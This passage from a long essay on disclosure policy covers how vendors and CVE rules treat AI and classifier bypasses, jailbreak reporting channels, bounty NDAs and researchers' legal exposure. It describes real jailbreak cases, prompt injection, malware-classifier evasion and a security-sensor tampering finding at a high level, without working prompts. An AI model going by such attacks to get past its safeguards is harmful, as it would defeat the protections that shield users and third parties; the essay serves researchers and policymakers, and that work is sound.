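A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), names types of mistake rather than individual flaws. Its entry CWE-1039 covers products that use machine learning to recognise things and mishandle inputs altered to mislead them, which describes most of these bypasses. Prompt injection has its own entry, which MITRE (2024), the organisation that runs both lists, added in version 4.16. MITRE's *CWE-1427* attributes the weakness to how an application builds its prompts, but also states that the model often can't tell which language in a prompt is malicious. An instance of a weakness listed in CWE isn't necessarily a vulnerability.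 Spring and colleagues note that the list is unclear on whether software can have a listed weakness that can't be used to harm it.

Under its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft will issue a security update for a reported flaw only if the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. A boundary separates code and data with different levels of trust, such as one user's files from another's. Some features, which Microsoft calls defence in depth, give extra protection but have limitations by design. They include AppLocker, which restricts the programs a computer will run. Microsoft doesn't by default issue an update for a bypass of such a feature, though it may fix the bypass in a later version of Windows. It reasons that the bypass alone poses no direct risk, because the attacker still needs another vulnerability or has to trick somebody.

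The criteria don't list malware classifiers, but the reasoning applies well to them. It applies less well to email filters, because a phishing message is meant to trick someone and the filter may be the last defense against it. Microsoft has separate criteria for AI, called the AI Bug Bar.

European law, by contrast, tends to treat bypasses as vulnerabilities. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks on "AI specific vulnerabilities", including inputs designed to make a model err, which the act also calls model evasion, another name for a bypass. However, an ordinary antivirus product or mail filter would rarely be high-risk, because the act's recitals say that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

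The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software sold in the EU, defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition has no exception for imperfect detection. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. An antivirus vendor that read "susceptibility" literally would have to send these warnings constantly. Regulators presumably don't want that, and some limit like the CVE programme's seems necessary. The duty falls on the manufacturer and doesn't oblige an independent finder to tell anyone.

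### Whether a model can have a CVE

The 2020 paper by Spring and colleagues is a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They chose identifiers because so much else depends on them. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one, and when federal rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the database". Commercial scanners also rely on identifiers, checking which version of a program a computer runs and looking up the identifiers for that version. People who maintain systems are therefore unlikely to notice a flaw without an identifier, however well known it is among researchers. Spring and colleagues hoped that a shared identifier would give the two groups something to talk about and introduce academics to the concerns of people who run systems.

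They consider two things that might receive an identifier. The first is the learning algorithm. The catalogue has a precedent in CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files. Every program that relied on MD5 for security inherited the weakness. Engineers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, but nobody yet has a way of training classifiers that removes their susceptibility to altered inputs. An identifier for the learning algorithm would therefore mark thousands of products as vulnerable indefinitely, with no fix for their owners to install.

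The other candidate is the model object, the particular trained file that a vendor ships. It is a better candidate because the vendor can replace it, give the new model a version number and tell customers which version they need. Cylance's 2019 update would have fitted this pattern.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. It compares the model to a database that correctly runs a malicious query, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. It makes a partial exception only for a model deliberately corrupted through its training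 data, because people can track the specific corrupted file. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* criticises the CVE programme for leaving such files out, although the current rules allow a CNA to count a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious.

NVIDIA's argument works for a general-purpose model inside a larger application but is weaker for a product whose job is to detect attacks. NVIDIA blames the application for failing to "detect or bound adversarial queries", and in an antivirus product the application is the detector. By that reasoning, a serious and specific bypass could justify an identifier for the product, even if not for the model weights inside it.

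Cattell and Ghosh avoid the dispute by proposing a wider term, "flaw". They note that many serious reports about AI, particularly reports of bias, don't meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability, and they want a disclosure process that accepts them anyway. A finder who titles a report "flaw in your classifier" can direct the vendor to the evidence without first arguing about definitions. But the term is too broad to create obligations by itself, since a mail filter that wrongly blocks newsletters also has a flaw.

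### Four differences from 2022, four years on

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described four ways in which machine learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from traditional ones. Patches are harder to make, many systems are inherently vulnerable, a weakness may be specific to one user's model, and working exploits are less useful in practice than they look. Some of these differences have held up better than others since then.

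Lohn and Hoffman's evidence on patching came largely from image recognition. The winning entry in a competition to harden image classifiers required extra training on more than a billion images and lowered accuracy from 79% to 62%, yet altered images still fooled the classifier more than half the time. They also cite OpenAI's decision to leave a bug in GPT-3, an early large language model, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Removing a weakness from a model remains difficult, but responding to one has turned out to be easier than their brief suggests, because vendors can change what surrounds the model. Cylance did so within three days, and developers of language models can update a separate safety classifier without retraining the main model. Lohn and Hoffman would insist that these are mitigations, not fixes, but a customer may care more that the attack has stopped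 working than about how it was stopped.

The claim about inherent weakness has held up best. Lohn and Hoffman gave several reasons why a vendor might knowingly leave a model vulnerable: no complete fix exists, retraining costs too much, or the fix would make the product worse at its job or open it to a different attack. The CVE programme now takes much the same view when it refers to "inherently imperfect detection", and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats jailbreaks as a class of problem that nobody will ever fully solve. But accepting the claim too readily can be dangerous. Lohn and Hoffman report that the British government doesn't disclose vulnerabilities in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the ground that fixing them brings no benefit, and they warn that applying the same logic to machine learning would leave many users unaware of their risk.

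Whether each user gets a different model now depends on how the product is designed. Some email filters adapt to each recipient, so a message that gets past one person's filter may fail against a colleague's. The largest AI services serve the same few models to millions of people, so an attacker who finds a bypass for one account can expect it to work for others. A finder has to check which kind of product the bypass affects.

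Lohn and Hoffman concluded that disclosures should include more working exploits, since publishing them was less risky than for traditional software. This part of their brief has held up least well, and for malware it was doubtful even in 2022. One of the brief's examples is a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from image recognition, which fails if a single frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher. Someone sending malware, by contrast, needs only one success and loses little when an attempt fails. Skylight's 2019 technique was also fairly reliable. Defenders do need a way to test their own systems, but the claim of lower risk no longer applies to a bypass that works on most inputs.

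### Three disputed findings

The standard example of a CVE for machine learning is *CVE-2019-20634*, which concerns an email filter. According to the entry, Proofpoint Email Protection, in versions up to 8 September 2019, revealed its scores in email headers. An outsider who collected enough scores could build a copy of the filter's model and study it to learn how to write messages that the real filter would score favourably. MITRE, not Proofpoint, assigned the identifier. The CVE Program's board (2023) cited the entry in a discussion of AI as proof that CVEs for machine learning already existed.

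Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that every version of the product was affected but disputed how much that mattered. Proofpoint said the copied model belonged to a spam-detection engine that plays no part in blocking malware, and that the exposed number was only an interim score. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers had a newer engine as well, which adapts to each recipient in real time. These points are plausible, but Proofpoint offered no test of the attack against a typical customer. It advised customers to change a setting to close one route for the leak, and said they could also stop adding the scores to messages.

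Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 on CVSS, the severity scale, entering a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. The score therefore counts the leaked information but not the unwanted mail that might follow. CVSS has no obvious place to record that a detector now makes worse decisions. The catalogue's other labels fit no better. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a copy of the entry, lists the flaw under CWE-697, the class for incorrect comparisons, although the entry describes no incorrect comparison.

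This finding is both a vulnerability and a bypass. The product leaked information that helped outsiders attack it, a vulnerability specific to one product that a change of settings can reduce. The bypass that followed exploited the kind of mistakes spam filters ordinarily make. Under the 2026 rules, the leak would still be eligible for an identifier, but the bypass alone probably wouldn't be.

CERT/CC uses the word "vulnerability" much more freely. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one technique that worked on eight AI services and another that worked on seven, with almost the same wording each time. CERT/CC calls the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but considers the risk higher because they work on so many services. The note lists no CVE identifier. Later that year, CERT/CC's *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*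 (2025) took a similar approach to a company's AI voice agents, which had too many permissions and too few safeguards.

CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks includes a statement from only one vendor, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the matter a "traditional jailbreak attack", denied that it was an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its model's protections. The note's text lists DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak, but its vendor table marks DeepSeek as unaffected by it. According to the note, various vendors also supplied statements and altered their services, but the table contains no statement from any of the other six.

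DeepSeek had a point about the label, because the models gave answers they should have withheld, but no attacker gained entry to anyone's systems. OpenAI (2025) likewise limits its CVE policy to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, and a forbidden answer doesn't obviously do that. But the label made no difference to how CERT/CC handled the reports. It notified five of the seven vendors 50 days before publishing, Meta 38 days before and X 17 days before. For the ChatGPT jailbreak in January, it had given OpenAI 45 days, its standard period for software.

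In December 2023, the consultancy SEC Consult reported that someone with administrator rights on a Windows computer could pause part of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, the program that watches for attacks. Hacking tools that the sensor normally stopped then ran, although it still blocked some dangerous actions, such as stealing passwords from memory. The technique involved no model error. CrowdStrike closed the report within a day of receiving full details, calling the problem a "detection gap" and saying that an administrator who does this crosses no security boundary. SEC Consult tried other contacts until April 2024 and gave up. In February 2025 its staff discovered by chance that CrowdStrike had changed the sensor to prevent the pause, and they published their account.

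CrowdStrike's argument had good precedent in Microsoft's criteria. Under these, administrators control a computer's security and can disable its protections, so an administrator who interferes with the core of Windows crosses no boundary. But CrowdStrike already stopped administrators from killing the same process, which suggests that it meant to protect the sensor from them. Competing products from Microsoft and Malwarebytes also blocked attempts to pause them. The weakness was in one product's code, and one change seems to have removed it, so "software vulnerability of limited effect" describes it better than "detection gap".

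CrowdStrike had accepted a similar finding before. In 2022 the security firm modzero found that an administrator could get around the feature that prevents people from uninstalling the sensor, and CrowdStrike's *Security Advisories* list that flaw as CVE-2022-2841. CrowdStrike may have treated SEC Consult's finding differently because the protection it defeated was unstated rather than named. According to modzero (2022), CrowdStrike at first rejected modzero's report too, then quietly began to flag the demonstration as malicious, a detection that modzero says was easy to get around. That response amounted to treating a fault in the code as a gap in detection. For two other flaws in the sensor in 2025, CrowdStrike released fixes and details together and cited best practice in coordinated disclosure.

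### Whether the label should settle the duty to notify

Skylight's rule requires private notice for a vulnerability but not for a bypass. The rule is simple, a finder can apply it before contacting anyone, and it spares researchers from reporting every file that a product misses.

| Finding | What failed | Label under the questions above | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware past Cylance, 2019 | The model | Bypass | None |
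| Spam past Proofpoint, 2019 | Exposed scores, then the model | Both | CVE-2019-20634 |
| Uninstalling CrowdStrike's sensor, 2022 | Protection against removal | Software vulnerability | CVE-2022-2841 |
| Pausing CrowdStrike's sensor, 2023 | Protection against tampering | Software vulnerability | None mentioned by SEC Consult |
| Two jailbreaks on up to eight services, 2025 | The models and their safeguards | Bypass | None shown by CERT/CC |

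The rule would have required modzero to warn CrowdStrike about its flaw, but would have let Skylight publish, without warning the vendor, a method that got most malware past a widely used product. modzero's *Ridiculous Vulnerability Disclosure Process with CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor* (2022) describes the flaw's overall risk as "very limited" because the attacker needed high privileges to begin with. A duty meant to protect users shouldn't apply to the smaller risk and exempt the larger one.

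The CVE programme's decision is not a good substitute for the finder's own judgment. The programme says that it neither follows nor requires any particular disclosure policy. Its rules exist to keep a catalogue consistent, and they give great weight to the vendor's opinion. If the label determined whether the finder had a duty to notify the vendor, a vendor could create that duty by calling the finding a "vulnerability" afterwards, as Cylance did, or remove it by calling the finding a "detection gap" and then fixing the product anyway.

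Notice can still help when no complete fix exists. Proofpoint couldn't make its filter infallible, but it could tell customers which setting to change. Lohn and Hoffman would go further and direct more disclosures to users and their security teams, who have to decide whether to keep relying on a product that nobody can fully repair. A bypass may therefore call for a different audience or deadline from a software vulnerability, but classifying a finding as a bypass isn't enough reason to warn nobody.

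Distinguishing a bypass from a software vulnerability is most useful when a finding is both. The leak in Proofpoint's product was an ordinary software flaw with a standard fix, and under the existing norm its finder owed the vendor private notice. Anyone who published the evasion first, on the ground that it was only a bypass, would have had to explain where the scores came from, which would have revealed the leak.

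## Finding a reporting channel and knowing its legal terms

Many companies that build AI products publish no address for security reports, which makes it hard to notify them privately. Others publish one but reject reports about the model itself, or accept them only from people who have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The vendor's rules also affect what finders may publish later and how much legal risk they take by testing, so they should read the rules before they start.

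Companies that take reports usually run either a vulnerability disclosure programme, which explains how to report a flaw and how the company will respond, or a bug bounty, which also pays for valid reports. Both have a scope that lists the products and types of flaw the company wants to hear about. Some companies run their own programme, and others use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts the rules and handles submissions.

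### What AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) is the first systematic survey of how these programmes treat AI. Piao, Woods and Li took lists of AI products in nine categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and reduced them to 264 companies. For each company they looked for a security.txt file, a standard file in which a website names its security contact. They then searched three bounty platforms and the web, and checked the company's own site. A finder looking for a channel can follow the same steps.

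They found no channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Some of the 96 may have a contact that the search missed, but an outside finder would probably miss it too. Another 21 companies offered little more than an email address. About 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme and 40% ran a bounty, although ten programmes were private, so only invited researchers could see the scope. Of the companies that provide models, 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

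The survey is weaker evidence about antivirus and email-filter vendors because its sample centers on companies that make models, applications that generate text or images, and tools for training models. Security companies have had more practice at receiving reports, but SEC Consult gave up after four months even though it had a channel to CrowdStrike.

Only 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI in their rules. Piao and colleagues collected 422 passages on AI from those rules and sorted them by subject. Two of them sorted the same 100 passages independently and mostly agreed. They also counted how often the rules put each type of finding in or out of scope:

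| Type of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting past authorisation checks | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Inputs altered to mislead a model | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A bypass of a malware classifier belongs in the row for altered inputs, where four of the five mentions are favourable. A finder can't infer much about the next vendor from only five mentions.

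Vendors nearly always accept findings that they define by the damage done to a system's security (29 of 32 such mentions were in scope). They refuse far more often when they define the finding by what the model wrote, or by a popular name such as jailbreaking. A finder whose prompt injection exposes another customer's files would therefore do better to open the report with the exposed files and explain the technique later. This won't help someone who has only got a message past a filter.

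Vendors gave several reasons for leaving AI findings out. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five objected that nobody could reproduce it consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. A finder can answer some of these objections with measurements, such as a success rate over several hundred attempts, but even a high rate is unlikely to persuade a vendor that considers the behaviour normal.

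Most vendors with a reporting channel don't mention AI in their policies. Piao and colleagues put 115 companies in this "silent" group, against 46 that clarify to some degree what they want. The remaining 103 either have no channel or explicitly refuse reports about AI. Silent vendors may still act on a report. The policy of Cursor, an AI code editor, did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. For 49 of the silent vendors, the bounty platform had added AI categories to its submission form, so a finder can file a report without knowing whether the vendor will consider it. A short message asking whether the vendor takes such reports, with no technical details, has little downside.

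The rules also change quickly. The survey recorded 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, starting with Tripadvisor, which excluded its AI product in December 2018. Nubank, a Brazilian bank in the sample, described its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary. A finder who relies on last year's scope may assume that a product is covered when it is now excluded, or excluded when it is now covered.

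### The large developers' rules on jailbreaks

In August 2026, the largest AI developers still disagreed about whether they wanted outsiders to report jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares their rules. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Both are campaigning for better reporting channels, and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored.

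| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty covering the same weapons | Researchers apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Programme for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement |
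| Google | Feedback button or legal-complaint form inside the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Safety email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | No route in its disclosure programme | Jailbreaks out of scope |

Piao and colleagues count Google among the nine vendors that do most to encourage AI reports, because it describes in detail what it wants and runs a separate programme for abuse of its products. But it excludes jailbreaks. Google told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. It has also argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle such problems, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

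Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen a few examples. If so, a report is useful within days, even if the underlying weakness lasts for years. They don't show that such defences catch every variation, and Google may be right that a complete fix isn't achievable. But the lack of a complete fix is mainly a reason not to pay a bounty for each jailbreak. A company that doesn't pay for jailbreaks can still provide an address where someone reads the reports.

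The argument about the user's own session is sound for ordinary software, where a flaw that affects only the person exploiting it is rarely urgent. It is weak for a model that gives out weapons instructions, because the user can use them to harm other people.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the routes Google does offer. The feedback button lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but the user gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the complaint. On the legal form, users explain why the content is unlawful in their country. Neither route has a place to describe the method that produced the answer, which an engineer would need.

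Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks began under political pressure. An alleged narrow jailbreak had led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. When the model returned, Anthropic opened the programme on HackerOne and published a list of what its safety classifiers should block. The list sorts requests into four groups:

- Anthropic prohibits some uses outright, such as writing ransomware or hiding malware from antivirus programs.
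- It also blocks high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits, until it can check who is asking.
- It expects to allow many lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large share of them as a safety margin.
- It doesn't mean to block benign work such as debugging or installing patches.

A finder can use the list to check whether a result counts as a bypass. Getting Fable 5 to scan a public website probably doesn't, even if the model refused the same request earlier. Anthropic also excludes techniques that reveal the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, because Anthropic publishes that prompt. It rates accepted reports on a draft severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity.

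Few programmes are this specific. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers otherwise grade jailbreaks by criteria that outsiders can't see, and one may treat as minor what another considers severe. They would like Anthropic to offer the same terms for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons. A leaked method could do more harm in that field, which is an argument for more secrecy, but they think the difference in terms has more to do with how hard the government pressed Anthropic on cyber.

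### What a non-disclosure agreement costs

The non-disclosure agreements in these bounties, unlike an embargo, have no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express ...". Under OpenAI's terms, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." A finder who signs may never be able to describe the work, even in general terms after the flaw is fixed.

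The word "communications" also means that if OpenAI rejects a report or rates it as trivial, the finder can't publish the correspondence and let others judge. Users of the forum Hacker News similarly objected that signed participants in OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 had no recourse after a rejection.

Many jailbreaks work on several developers' models with little change, as CERT/CC found in 2025, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements don't clearly permit a participant to tell anyone beyond the first developer. Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly permits this. A finder who already has a working technique should ask before signing whether the agreement covers earlier work and whether they may tell other affected companies.

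Developers have reason to want some secrecy, because a prompt that reliably produces weapons instructions is dangerous, and so are the instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and propose confidentiality agreements that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed period. The agreements would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. This seems fair, because the public can learn that a safeguard failed, and roughly how badly, without learning how to defeat it.

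Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Two reasons are payment and permission to test, but some capable people will still refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no safe way outside the bounties to report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons to a developer. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead.

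### Reports that went nowhere

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address xAI gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may encourage this kind of silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. By that reasoning, a company is safer if it never acknowledges the report. This is plausible, but they have no evidence that it influenced xAI, and an understaffed inbox would have produced the same result. Fear of lawsuits may also push companies to reply, since an ignored email with screenshots attached would look bad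 in court.

This kind of silence from vendors predates chatbots. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues found that characters invisible to a human reader could mislead commercial language-processing systems. Boucher's team notified the vendors of several systems but received little response, and most of the vendors had made no fix at that time.

Personal contacts don't guarantee action either. Gleave knows people at several large developers, and his organisation tests their models before release. He says the developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. He and Barton-Cooper have sometimes had to approach individual staff to get a report to the right team, which most researchers can't do.

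According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek-language account of a December 2026 complaint, a researcher working with people from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Anthropic's Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, he retried one of them, which he calls Inception, and exactly the same prompts worked. He says that Anthropic did not answer his further reports.

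This is one man's account, reported second-hand. Inception is also the name of the first of two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note, and CERT/CC had notified Anthropic of both on 6 March that year. If the two Inceptions are the same, the jailbreak still worked 21 months after that notification.

Anthropic may have been right to call the problem resolved at the time, but developers replace their models every few months, and a defence that worked on one model may not carry over to the next. A software patch normally stays in later versions, whereas developers have to retest old jailbreaks on each new model. The finder can't tell from the word "resolved" whether anyone is doing that, and should ask which models the fix covers.

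### The British proposal

In a 2025 joint blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, proposed programmes specifically for bypasses. They call the two kinds "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes" and "Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes", according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. They modelled both on the NCSC's existing toolkit for ordinary software flaws, which includes a sample policy that a company can adapt. Such a programme avoids the argument over whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability, because a finder only has to show that a safeguard failed.

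Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. The developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. It should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders to look. It should make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one an identifier and letting researchers copy and share the relevant conversation. Google's feedback button would not meet the advice on tracking, and the bounties with unpublished grading criteria do poorly at defining scope.

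The two agencies warned that sorting and managing reports takes considerable staff time and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They wanted developers to have mature security management first, because developers without it might not handle the reported bypasses properly. The xAI case fits this warning, since a reporting address existed but the report had no visible effect.

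This advice conflicts somewhat with that of Piao and colleagues, who want every vendor without a channel to publish at least an email contact. A small company may take years to develop mature processes, and finders will have nowhere to report in the meantime. But publishing an address and ignoring it may be worse than having none, since a finder can lose weeks waiting for a reply. A company that publishes an address should at least state honestly how soon somebody will read the message. Among the policies that mention AI, 65% make some commitment about response, compared with 31% of the others.

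The NCSC and AISI left several questions open, including what participants should get in return, how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used, and how public the programmes should be. By May 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, was advising companies to decide explicitly how they would take in AI findings before the number of reports forced them to. It regarded universal jailbreaks as a problem that requires several vendors to coordinate, so one company's programme can't handle them alone.

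### Legal exposure

A researcher testing an antivirus program usually has a copy on their own computer, so the main legal risks come from the software licence and copyright law. A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers, so testing it also raises questions under hacking laws, and the vendor can close the researcher's account.

Software licences often forbid reverse engineering (taking a program apart to learn how it works). Some also forbid customers to test the product or publish results without permission. NSS Labs, a US company that tested security products, fought over such terms for two years. In February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS from publishing test results for its Falcon product, arguing that NSS had obtained access improperly and breached CrowdStrike's terms. The judge refused an emergency order, and NSS published the results.

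In 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other antivirus vendors and an industry group that sets testing standards, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent tests, partly through their licence terms. NSS and CrowdStrike settled in 2019. NSS withdrew its report, conceding that the test was incomplete and that it had not configured the product properly. Cylance initially suggested that Skylight had made the same configuration mistake. The settlement did not resolve whether a vendor can enforce a clause against testing, and a small research firm may not want to pay for a court case to find out.

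Security researchers in the US face less risk of federal prosecution than they once did. In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. The policy covers people who test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so states can still bring charges under their own laws, and companies can still sue.

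This wording again raises the question of whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability. Skylight insisted that it had found only a bypass, which would have been awkward if the firm had later needed to rely on a policy written for people who investigate vulnerabilities. A prosecutor might well accept that a bypass is a "security flaw", but would find that harder if the researcher had denied finding any flaw.

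The Digital Millennium Copyright Act raises a similar difficulty because it forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already protects good-faith security research. In 2024, researchers and their supporters asked for another to cover research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian refused in October on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from AI companies' control over their own services rather than from the Act's ban.

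That reasoning suggests that a researcher who sends unwelcome prompts to a chatbot often isn't circumventing anything in the act's sense. But the refusal left the researchers without the clear permission they wanted, and a copyright exemption couldn't have stopped a company from closing their accounts anyway.

The legal position is worse for researchers in Britain. The CyberUp campaign, which wants to reform the Computer Misuse Act 1990, told The Record that any disclosure by a researcher in the UK "still carries serious legal risks", even as more organisations adopt disclosure policies. By March 2026 the government was working out the scope of a legal defence for legitimate security researchers, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Until such a defence is in force, a British researcher depends heavily on the owner's permission.

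### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't. Together, that works out at roughly 54 companies, or about one in five of the 264 vendors in their sample.

A safe harbour promise may not cover findings outside the programme's scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that asking a model for harmful output breaks the developer's usage policy, and that the safe harbour may not clearly apply if the developer has excluded jailbreaks from its security programme. A researcher who reports a jailbreak in good faith could therefore have no protection, even though the company advertises a safe harbour on its website.

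In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make the usual promise not to sue and a separate promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing legitimate safety work. The second promise matters because a researcher who loses access can't finish the tests or check a fix. For someone who studies hosted models, suspension is much more likely than a lawsuit.

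In January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to protect researchers. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive conflicting terms of service. HackerOne has a commercial interest in such testing because it sells bug bounty and AI red teaming (attacking a system to test it) services, as listed in its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026). The text is still useful to researchers because it explicitly covers AI testing, so they don't have to argue that a jailbreak is a security flaw.

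The promise binds only the company that makes it, and only for systems that company controls. Many AI products run on another developer's model. If a researcher tests an email assistant whose maker has adopted the text, the developer of the underlying model has promised nothing and can still close the account through which the assistant works. Researchers often can't tell which model a product uses, so Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either pass reports on or name their suppliers. When asking a vendor whether it takes reports, a researcher can also ask who supplies the model.

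## Whether to notify the vendor before publishing

A finder who has located a reporting address still has to decide whether to notify the vendor before publishing. Researchers who published without doing so have given at least six reasons. Most are good reasons to publish something, or to publish soon, but few are reasons not to tell the vendor first.

### Arguments for publishing without notice

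Skylight argued that a bypass isn't a software vulnerability, so the usual duty to notify the vendor doesn't apply. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, makes a more careful version of this argument. Its author obtained jailbreaks in 4 of 15 conversations and told none of the companies, because the approaches were widely known and the tests had found "no novel technical vulnerability".

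The argument about novelty is stronger than the one about the label, since a developer learns little from hearing that a familiar approach still works. But the author also withheld the exact prompts in case they helped attackers. A prompt too useful to attackers to publish would probably be useful to the developer too, and telling three companies is not much work.

Researchers also argue that they owe no single vendor a warning because the weakness they found affects a whole class of products. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) sets a sensible limit on this argument. It concerns AI agents whose software passes a server's instructions on to the model. The researchers read the code and documentation of existing products and found that this behaviour was intended and that the relevant specification recommends it. They saw no need to report the general result privately, but promised to notify the maintainers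 before calling any named product exploitable. They had also begun to warn the maintainers of one program whose defence was too narrow.

Skylight would have failed that test, because it named Cylance in the title of its post and tested no other product. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he suspected the same process would work on products from Deep Instinct and Endgame, "but probably not the exact same method". If he was right, he had a reason to warn all three vendors before publishing, but Skylight didn't warn any of them.

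Warning a whole class of vendors takes a lot of work, but it is possible. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports notifying 28 language model providers in June 2025 of a side-channel flaw, which leaks information through incidental signals such as timing. By October, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft had put defences in place. Other providers declined, and several never answered despite repeated messages. When the paper came out in November, users of those four providers were safer than they would have been if it had come out in June, though not everyone was protected.

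Another argument is that if no real patch exists, waiting for one gains nothing. Ashkenazy thought it would take Cylance a while to correct its model. The premise is often right, but some researchers draw the opposite conclusion. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls jailbreak findings like its own "inherently complex to fix", and its findings were held back to give the companies more time.

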